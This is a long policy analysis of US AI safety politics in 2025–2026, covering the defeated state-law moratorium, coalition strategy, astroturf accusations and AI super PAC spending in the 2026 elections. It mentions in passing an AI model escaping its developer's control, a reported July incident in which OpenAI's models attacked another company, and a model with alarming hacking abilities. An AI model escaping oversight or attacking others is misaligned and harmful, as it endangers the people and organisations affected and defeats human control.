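- Trial lawyers wanted to keep the right to sue over injuries, fraud and deaths.
- Musicians and other artists had a Tennessee law that protected their voices and likenesses.

*10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, compiled by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists most of the opponents' reasons. Hardly any of these reasons involve catastrophe. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years, so it could not quickly replace anything Congress undid.

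Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the moratorium to broadband grants so that it would qualify for a budget bill, which gave even governors with no interest in AI a reason to object. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that opponents warned states they could lose access to the whole $42 billion broadband fund, rather than only the $500 million of new money.

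On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. The moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the deal collapsed within a day. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups circulated it in the Senate, while Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on Tuesday.

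The final vote makes the victory look safer than it was. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so Cruz could lose three Republican votes and still win. A reporter quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* counted only three likely Republican opponents even after Blackburn backed out. Once a fourth seemed likely, senators had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for a provision that was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

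Cruz, on the losing side, gave a good example of the devil shift. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others, but did not mention the Republican governors. On the winning side, an advocate at the Economic Security Project accused Cruz and his "Big Tech pals" of trying to trick people.

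AI safety groups deserve some of the credit, because they found the flaw in the exemptions and told the right people about it. But Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that exempted laws protecting children and artists. Transformer credits the win more to groups opposed to big technology companies than to AI safety groups, and thinks a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. That seems right for the summer of 2025, since very few of the organisations on the list would have spent a weekend defending rules on catastrophic risk.

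### Why it is harder to agree on a bill

Amba Kak said in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*, "It’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want." Each group that opposed the moratorium only had to see that its own favourite law was in danger, and could do so without liking the others' laws. With a new bill, each group has to decide whether the same text is worth its time. Passing an ordinary bill also usually takes 60 senators, whereas four Republicans could defeat the moratorium.

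Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that AI safety groups will be junior partners in any such alliance. An organisation worried about jobs has no good reason to back a law on catastrophic risk when it could get one on jobs. Safety groups could try to attach a clause to somebody else's bill, but he expects their partners to drop the clause when the bargaining gets difficult.

Suppose, for example, that a child-safety bill has the 60 votes it needs. Adding a clause on testing the most capable models gains one senator and loses three, leaving the bill with 58. The parents' groups could get their law by dropping the clause, and they almost certainly would. They would keep it only if the safety groups could bring in at least three senators instead of one, or make dropping it hurt the parents' groups in some other way.

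Leicht fears that industry money will make this worse. A super PAC that may not dare to oppose a popular children's bill can still attack one obscure clause in it, and parents' groups might leave safety advocates out of meetings to avoid its attention. He proposed that safety groups negotiate with the industry while both still had influence, accepting the preemption of some state laws in exchange for strong federal rules on the most capable models.

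The policies that Arnold and Toner recommend offer another solution, because a clause that serves several groups is harder to cut than one added for a single group. For instance, if one incident-reporting law covered both a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a model that escapes its developer's control, parents would have a reason to defend the reporting system. But such a law would apply to many more companies and so create more opponents, including the start-ups that legislators deliberately exempted from SB 53.

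### The conservative letter of May 2026

In May 2026 the group Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures, asking him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before their release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). The signatories included Bannon and Amy Kremer, the Tea Party veteran who chairs Humans First. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

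This demand was much more specific than opposition to a moratorium, and it concerned the dangers that AI safety groups care about most. The letter listed threats to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and biosecurity, and the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* compares AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments already control. The signatories and the average AI researcher probably disagree about religion, immigration and the size of government, but they could still share the policy core belief that no company should decide alone whether a dangerous model is ready.

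Some had come to that belief through religion. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and signed the letter, told Woolf that many on the right see the issue as one of "man's place in the cosmos", because God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon, said it was blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. Others had come to distrust the companies because of concerns about children, jobs or states' rights.

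However, the list of names also shows that the existing AI safety movement was involved. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* notes that one signatory came from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Safety advocates had evidently helped bring their own request to conservatives, who then agreed to it.

The 60 allies who signed the letter did not get the compulsory testing they asked for. Trump was already planning to sign an order under which companies could volunteer their models for testing up to 90 days before release, but on May 21 he called off the signing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes this to last-minute calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. These three men had more influence than the letter's signatories. Trump signed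 a version on June 2, but the testing remained voluntary (Ars Technica, *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem*, 2026). Still, Sacks apparently worried that a later government could make the testing compulsory, which suggests that he took the demand seriously.

### Local campaigns against data centres

Opponents of data centres, unlike the other groups, can appeal to a local decision-maker with the power to reject a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a huge complex called Project Blue after residents objected to its demand for water and power. That December the council of Chandler, near Phoenix, voted 7–0 against another data centre. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator lobbying for the industry, had told the city that federal preemption was coming and that it should act while it still had a choice.

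These campaigns give people a clear threat to oppose, a public meeting to attend and a visible result. They also cross party lines more easily than most arguments about AI, since electricity bills rise for Republicans and Democrats alike. Both features make the campaigns attractive places for AI safety groups to recruit.

Groups that join forces may disagree about what counts as winning. After Tucson's vote, the developer switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and continued the project outside the city. That addressed one of the residents' main objections, but not what the computers would be used for. A company that loses in one town can also build in the next, so local refusals may change where models are trained without making them safer.

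In Sabatier's terms, the neighbours and the safety groups agree on a secondary question about one site. They may also share a distrust of AI companies, which could become a policy core belief if they keep working together. An organiser would do better to ask a few of the most committed neighbours to advocate for a state safety bill than to assume the whole campaign supports one.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

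In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that trying to turn this discontent into a mass movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. He worries about expert credibility and unruly protesters, and also makes four arguments about the nature of the cause.

*AI safety groups must keep changing their demands.* People join a movement for specific demands and can feel betrayed when leaders drop them. But researchers keep revising their views on which AI policies would help. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, would already have an unworkable demand. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did well because its one demand never changed. The demands that AI safety groups can win, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are also too modest to excite a crowd.

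Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI is falling. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and show that they are still making progress. Some apparent victories in AI safety could even be harmful, for example if companies stopped releasing their most dangerous models but kept using them internally.

*Larger causes will take over the movement.* Most people who support AI regulation care more about jobs, inequality or big technology companies than about loss of control. As the 2028 election approaches, politicians will offer them simpler and more popular demands, which the movement will adopt.

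*Paid organising discredits real support.* Leicht thinks the moratorium failed partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. Politicians treat a few activists as a sign of much wider opinion. A senator who assumes that each of 5,000 activists speaks for 20 quieter voters will count 100,000 votes. After learning that professionals recruited and paid for the activists, the senator may count only 5,000 and may start to doubt the people who wrote in unprompted as well.

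Leicht would instead fund narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as workers or artists, on the issues that concern it. He gives the example of Encode, which began as an organisation of teenagers and combined youth advocacy with work on bills against sexual images of children. Such a group is harder to capture for other causes, and its mistakes do less damage to AI safety organisations because few people associate the two.

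### Replies, and what has happened since

The argument about changing requests is weaker than it looks, because supporters can hold a general belief, such as that somebody independent should test dangerous models before release, and leave the thresholds to specialists. Legislators can likewise write the general requirement into law and let an agency update the thresholds. The conservative letter made this sort of request, and it would still make sense if the next generation of models worked quite differently. However, members who leave the details to others may not notice when a compromise has removed the substance of a bill.

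AI safety campaigners are at a disadvantage because they can't see whether they are reducing risk. The physicians who campaigned against nuclear war had the same problem, and they counted treaties and warheads instead. AI campaigners can count laws, audits and companies that publish test results. Incident reports are a worse measure, because a rise might only mean that companies are reporting incidents more honestly.

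Events so far support Leicht's argument about capture. The largest protests have been about data centres, and the ChatGPT boycott was about Trump and the Pentagon. Neither campaign has asked for AI safety rules. The conservative letter is the main exception, though it came from a small group of leaders.

The evidence for his preference for narrow groups is mixed. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064, which would have required companion chatbots to meet safety standards before companies offered them to minors. Parents who had lost children campaigned for the bill, and they were a highly sympathetic group with a narrow request. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* attributes the veto to industry pressure. Newsom signed a milder chatbot bill the same day, and two weeks earlier he had signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk that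 had no comparable public sympathy behind it. The strictness of a bill may have mattered more than the kind of group asking for it.

Encode is also less narrow than Leicht suggests. It helped sponsor SB 1047 and SB 53, neither of which is specifically about young people. It seems to have succeeded by using a clear identity to enter the debate and then working on the central questions of AI safety. That would support a compromise between Leicht's position and the movement builders' more than it would support Leicht's position alone.

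The alliance against preemption held together when the Trump administration and its allies tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill. Justin reports in *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* that the Republican governors of Arkansas, Utah and Florida publicly opposed the president. Congress left preemption out of the final bill, and Trump turned to an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. PauseAI and others were by then openly trying to build a movement, which did not noticeably discredit the governors. Most of the governors were defending their own powers, though, so nobody could plausibly have called them hired activists.

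Leicht also expected rules for the most capable models to become a marginal issue as public interest in AI grew. Instead, they gained attention in 2026, when Congress received the FRONTIER Act and two senators began work on another bill. The main cause seems to have been a series of shocks, including Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed the government in April, and the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another company. Sabatier's framework predicts that major change usually follows a shock, which shifts attention and resources between coalitions. A coalition can use such a moment if it has already taken the time to prepare a bill and find some allies and a few sympathetic legislators. None of the federal bills has become law yet.

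### The dispute over safety money in conservative groups

Leicht's prediction about astroturfing soon came true. In the spring of 2026 conservative writers accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose donors have funded much AI safety work. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group a "censorship vehicle" for the left, and Sacks repeated the charge on X. He had made a similar charge in 2025, when he spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

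Calling Humans First astroturf, or fake grassroots, combines several claims that need checking separately.

| Claim | What the public evidence shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety staff founded Humans First | The Dossier names two employees of the Center for AI Safety who incorporated it | The group's own account of its founding |
| Safety donors pay for it | The Center for AI Safety has received over $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, but the article gives no sum for Humans First | Donors' names and amounts |
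| It has few ordinary members | Staff of allied organisations reportedly filled its early Instagram account | Counts of active members and local groups |
| Its real aim is censorship | Assertion only; the letter to Trump is about testing dangerous models | Publication of the bills it drafts |

The claim about the founders is the best supported. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also describes a role for effective altruists in the origins of Humans First, and reports that some of Trump's allies wonder because of this whether the group is astroturf. Humans First once called itself a nonpartisan social movement and now calls itself a conservative one. Someone who joined the conservative version might fairly feel misled on learning who started it.

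The conservatives who signed its letter may still have been sincere. Bannon had been warning his audience about AI for more than a year. Even The Dossier accepts that his views and those of the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be genuine, though it says the organisers "harvested" them. Finding people who already agree and giving them something to sign is ordinary organising. As a defender of effective altruism told Fortune (2025), the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn’t an argument against it".

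Other accusations cite very large sums. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* counts $5.9 billion that donors linked to effective altruism and Anthropic have already given and $37.8 billion that they have promised, so about 86% of the total has not been spent. The total covers many kinds of charity, and the report puts political giving at $611 million. The report also counts donations from Anthropic's investors, who may have given for reasons unrelated to AI. But it says that 99.8% of the political money went to one side, and if that is even roughly right, conservatives have an understandable reason to ask who is paying.

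AI safety groups have made the suspicion worse by keeping donors secret. Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards and funds three super PACs, has publicly named only one donor, Anthropic, which gave it $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Given that condition, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million must have come from someone else. Industry groups do something similar. Meta backs the American Edge Project, which lamented the moratorium's defeat on behalf of American innovation.

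If Humans First published its donors, the size of its largest gifts and the number of its active members, a legislator could judge how much of its support is local. Disclosure would also protect the group's real supporters, who currently cannot prove they are real. It would not satisfy critics who object to the policy itself, and it would give them names to attack. But journalists found the founders' names within months. A group that expects this loses little by publishing the information first, and it avoids looking secretive.

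### Whether to side with one party

Siding with the Democrats has advantages. Their voters worry more about AI, and all three states with strong AI safety laws, California, New York and Illinois, had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed them. A party can also keep working on an issue for years, while a loose alliance of unions and pastors may not last that long. In those states, a bill may need only Democratic support to pass.

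In Congress, even a party with 55 senators would need five from the other side to pass most laws, and Leicht warns that a partisan AI bill would be unlikely to get through the Senate. The president can also veto a bill or adopt parts of it by executive order. While Trump is in office, people like Bannon have access to him that most Democratic advocates lack.

Every Democratic senator opposed the moratorium, but stopping it also took opposition from Republican governors, Republican senators and conservative broadcasters. These conservatives could oppose it because nobody had yet made AI rules a test of party loyalty. If AI safety became a Democratic cause, Blackburn's next decision on AI rules would be much harder, because callers to her office would be asking her to help the Democrats.

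Neutrality also has drawbacks. An alliance that includes both Bannon and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has to avoid many subjects, and its members will campaign against one another in every federal election. Hiring Republicans to make a mostly Democratic organisation look bipartisan is also risky, because critics have learned to look for this. Conservative groups would be more convincing if they raised their own money, chose their own leaders and sometimes disagreed with the rest of the alliance.

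Sabatier's idea of weak coordination suits this arrangement. A church network in Tennessee and a union in New York can coordinate without a joint organisation or a common donor, as long as each knows which bill is coming up and what the other is asking for. A Republican senator and a Democratic senator can then hear the same request in the same week, each from people they have reason to listen to. Safety groups can supply the legal analysis, as LawAI did for Blackburn, without presenting themselves as religious or labour groups.

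## Testing a constituency's strength in elections: the American campaigns of 2026

In the 2026 congressional elections, supporters and opponents of AI safety rules tried to show legislators that the issue could win or lose them a seat. Both sides worked mainly through super PACs.

### How a super PAC influences politicians it never attacks

A super PAC can influence legislators by threatening to spend against them, even if it never does. Suppose it has $10 million, enough to attack one sponsor of a bill, and an attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. A lone sponsor can expect to lose the full 20 points. If 50 legislators sponsor the bill and the super PAC picks its target at random, each has a 2% chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 0.4 points. The threat therefore works best against the first legislator to sponsor a bill, and advocates can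 weaken it by recruiting many sponsors at once. If every sponsor backs down, the super PAC keeps its $10 million and can make the same threat again.

The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, set the model in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary and $40 million helping a Republican defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee. Their advertisements rarely mentioned crypto and focused on whatever issues seemed likely to sway voters. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours tougher AI rules, said members of both parties were "scared" that the AI industry would do the same.

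Their fear doesn't prove that Fairshake caused Brown's defeat in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent even more against him, $64 million, and he won, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Republicans did well nationally in 2024 and Democrats did well in 2026, which could explain both results without Fairshake's spending. But legislators deciding in 2025 whether to sponsor an AI bill knew only the 2024 result.

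### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman. It wants a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws, and describes this as a "smart, clear, and consistent" framework (Leading the Future, 2025). One arm, American Mission, supports Republicans, and another, Think Big, supports Democrats. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, also handles communications for Fairshake.

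Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First in response. It backs candidates who want stronger safeguards, and it too has a PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

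Anthropic's gift can still help Public First's candidates even though it can't be used in elections. A nonprofit that pays for staff and issue advertising with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in the second quarter Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. The PAC got another $3.3 million from the network's main super PAC, which does have to name its donors. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Voters therefore couldn't trace about three quarters of the combined money to its source.

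A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, appeared in June. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that two Democratic operatives formed it to oppose Leading the Future and that its backers include union members and AI safety researchers. Some OpenAI staff gave to it to protest Brockman's donations. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost.

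Many of these networks' advertisements did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that quoted President Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another that said Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, stood up to drug companies. American Mission's first advertisement presented Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer, as a loyal Trump conservative. The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about American technology investment, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). By April at least seven congressional candidates in Texas had together received over $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

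An advertisement like this presents the candidate to voters as loyal to Trump, while the candidate and any colleague who reads the spending reports can see that the AI industry paid for it. This makes sense if the donors mainly want legislators to be grateful to them or afraid of them. But a win by such a candidate isn't evidence of what voters think about AI. Public First, on the other side from the industry, also used this method when it backed Maloy.

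Outsiders also have trouble finding out who made the advertisements. In May the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about both arms of Leading the Future. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the group's allegation that each arm sent over 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies, which registered on the same day and give mail centres as their addresses.

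### The primary in New York's 12th district

In October 2025 Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for the seat of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary winner can expect to win in November.

Bores made AI safety central to his campaign. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists his proposals, including mandatory reporting, independent safety tests for the most capable models and a possible kill switch. In April he added a plan to tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to people as compensation for lost jobs.

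Leading the Future picked Bores as its first target in November 2025. Its mailings and text messages barely mentioned AI safety. They attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration enforcement agency, which many Manhattan Democrats detest. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of those contracts, and pointed out that one of its co-founders was a donor to Leading the Future.

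His main opponent, Micah Lasher, was Nadler's protégé and had been Governor Hochul's policy director. Nadler and Hochul both endorsed Lasher. The table gives the largest sums outside donors spent.

| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Defeat Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | Elect Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
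| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and others linked to AI safety | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | Elect Lasher | At least $10 million |

On June 23 Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%.

The industry's attack may have worked. Bores lost by only four points, so even a small effect could have decided the race. But AI safety groups spent more than twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so the difference in their spending doesn't easily explain his loss.

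Another possible explanation is that Lasher was always likely to win. The outgoing congressman, the governor and Bloomberg all backed him, which would have made him a strong candidate in any year.

The attack may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when it began. The attack brought him national coverage and a great deal of money. On the betting market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained mostly at the expense of the other candidates, though he also narrowed Lasher's lead. Bores was nine points behind in an independent poll in April, and the gap was four points or less in polls in May.

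These explanations are compatible. The attack and the response to it probably made Bores a stronger candidate than he would otherwise have been, but he still lost to an opponent with better local connections. Nobody can separate the effects of the two sides' spending, because each spent more in response to the other.

The race was also a poor test of whether voters reward support for AI safety rules, because Lasher did not oppose regulation. He had promised a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on the government's use of AI for surveillance. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

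Both networks therefore failed in part. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, who thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that writing AI rules without the industry's input would make them targets, while Public First wanted to show that it would defend them. Bores lost, but anyone considering a similar bill could see that $8 million of attacks had attracted about $19 million of support. Leading the Future did not boast of beating him in its statement after the vote.

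If the network hoped to frighten other authors of state AI laws, it had little success. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House in November. These results don't rule out less visible deterrence, such as a legislator dropping a clause before anyone else sees the draft.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published spending totals for these campaigns differ by tens of millions of dollars. For the New York primary, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million, but only from Leading the Future and Public First. Adding the $5.8 million from You Can Push Back and DREAM NYC gives $27.1 million, which matches Transformer's total of over $27 million. Later reports put Public First's spending in that race at about $15 million instead of $13 million, and it isn't clear why.

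National totals vary for similar reasons. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) summarises CNBC's count of spending up to October 20, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White. NDTV Profit reports the networks' own totals.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two networks, primaries only | Sledge |
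| $58.1 million | Both sides, including smaller groups, primaries only | UA.News |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| At least $117 million | The networks' own totals, added together | NDTV Profit |

You Can Push Back and DREAM NYC account for most of the difference between the first two rows. The last row is probably so much larger because the FEC's records of spending on candidates leave out much of what the networks do. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which is not a federal election. Issue advertising and running costs may make up much of the rest of the gap.

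Whichever total is used, about three quarters or more of the money went to primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Field experiments support the focus on primaries, since Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact has more effect in them than in general elections. Sledge suggests that the networks may also have noticed that voters had turned against AI.

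### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. On a simple count, Leading the Future's candidates did much better than Public First's. Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided at the time of the count. The table uses the networks' own spending totals.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
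| Spending | $63 million | $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |
| Spending per candidate | $3.7 million | $1.1 million |
| Spending per winner | $6.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Spending per candidate without the New York primary | About $3 million | About $1 million |

By this count, Leading the Future spent about a fifth as much per winning candidate. But many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. In Oklahoma, it backed Kevin Hern, who was already the front-runner for the Republican Senate nomination and had Trump's support, according to Fox News.

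Suppose, for illustration, that without Leading the Future's help, 40 of the 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight, in close races, had a 30% chance. The expected number of winners would then be 40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.3, or about 41, so the group could have got its actual result without spending anything.

Fairshake had almost the same record in 2024, backing the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, also 85%. Politicians saw that as a triumph because the wins included three Senate and nine House battlegrounds. But Leading the Future lost most of its close races. American Mission spent over $500,000 on each of two Republicans who lost in North Carolina and Montana.

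White's *Election results* examines the primaries for 88 seats where AI and crypto super PACs had spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. They spent most heavily where the outcome was in doubt, and did worse in those races.

Public First's 59% needs to be interpreted just as carefully. In July it announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, and in November several of the Republicans it supported lost in a Democratic landslide. Supporting only Democrats would have given it a better record but fewer Republican allies in the Senate, where it needs some.

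Leading the Future's most expensive loss in November is also weaker evidence than it looks that the industry's money hurts the candidates it supports. American Mission and a linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the money arrived in the final weeks, when her seat already looked in danger. Donors who try to rescue struggling candidates will often lose, even if their money helps.

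To find out whether the spending had an effect, researchers would have to compare funded candidates with similar candidates who got no money. They could match candidates of the same party in seats with similar past results, and compare vote shares instead of wins. This method still wouldn't account for whatever the super PACs knew from private polls when they chose whom to support.

Random assignment would solve that problem. A network could list 40 acceptable candidates in contested primaries and fund 20 of them, chosen at random. If vote shares typically varied by ten percentage points for other reasons, the difference between the funded and unfunded groups would have a margin of error of about six points, so the experiment could detect only a large effect. Randomly choosing which households in one district receive mail would give a more precise estimate for much less money, but it would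 measure only the effect of the mail.

Deterred legislators attract no spending, so measuring deterrence requires a different comparison. Researchers could check whether legislators who faced a serious primary challenge became less willing to sponsor AI bills after August 2025 than those who did not.

### Whether donor money is a constituency

A super PAC can do part of what a constituency does, rewarding and punishing politicians, without needing members. This means it can be built quickly, but it can also be lost quickly, whereas a group of several hundred thousand voters would be much harder to break up. In September the New York Times reported that Brockman had backed out of giving Leading the Future a promised $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. With these two decisions, the network lost a large share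 of its expected income and its main claim to support from both parties.

Public First has the same weakness, since half of its nonprofit's money comes from Anthropic. The company has wanted many of the same rules as AI safety groups, but the bill it circulated in Congress in October was weaker than those groups would accept. If their interests diverge further, the groups will find out how many supporters they have without Anthropic.

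AI safety groups can reasonably answer that they had no time to build a mass membership before the industry's money arrived. A legislator facing millions of dollars in attacks needs money to respond, and a list of volunteers would help little. Money can also help build a constituency. In the hypothetical House district described earlier, telling more of the concerned voters where the candidates stood tripled the number who switched. Advertising could inform voters in this way, but they won't learn that the candidates differ on AI from an advertisement about Trump or drug companies.

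Ballot measures provide the best electoral evidence that does not depend on which candidates donors chose to back, because people vote directly on the issue. Stan reports that in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. These results show that opponents of data centres have a constituency that can win elections, but the measures did not cover AI testing or incident reporting.

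Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. That is plausible for data centres, but it remains a prediction for AI safety rules, because no member has yet lost a seat mainly for voting against such rules.

### What the wins can deliver

With 56 senators, Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate. In the House, where they have 259 seats, they would need at least 31. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", so Trump would probably want limits on state laws in return for signing the bill.

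These rules favour whoever wants to stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But safety advocates can use the same rules to block a federal law overriding state AI laws, which would now have to pass a Democratic House as well as win 60 votes in the Senate.

Donors also cannot count on the candidates they helped to share their positions. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries of Leading the Future, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for him. Leading the Future even supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author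 of the FRONTIER Act.

The two networks don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of all regulation. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies a key point of contention as whether a national system should override state laws or leave them in force. A winning candidate can want federal testing rules, as one side does, and still want them to replace state laws, as the other does.

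Congress has done little on AI safety rules since the election. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The vote shows that at least 60 senators can agree on a subject close to AI when it concerns household bills. However, this was not the vote on final passage, and the bill does not require anyone to test AI models.

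*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Members of both parties also want to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. As of December 2, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

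The most important change is to the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require more disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

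The election gave Trahan a reason to ask for more, because a Democratic House can pass the bill without Republican votes. The Senate still needs some, and some of the Republicans who could supply them may have been interested in the bill mainly because it limited state laws, which Trahan's version does much less. She may be asking for more than she expects to get so that she can make concessions later. If she isn't, the stronger bill could pass the House but not the Senate. Either way, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

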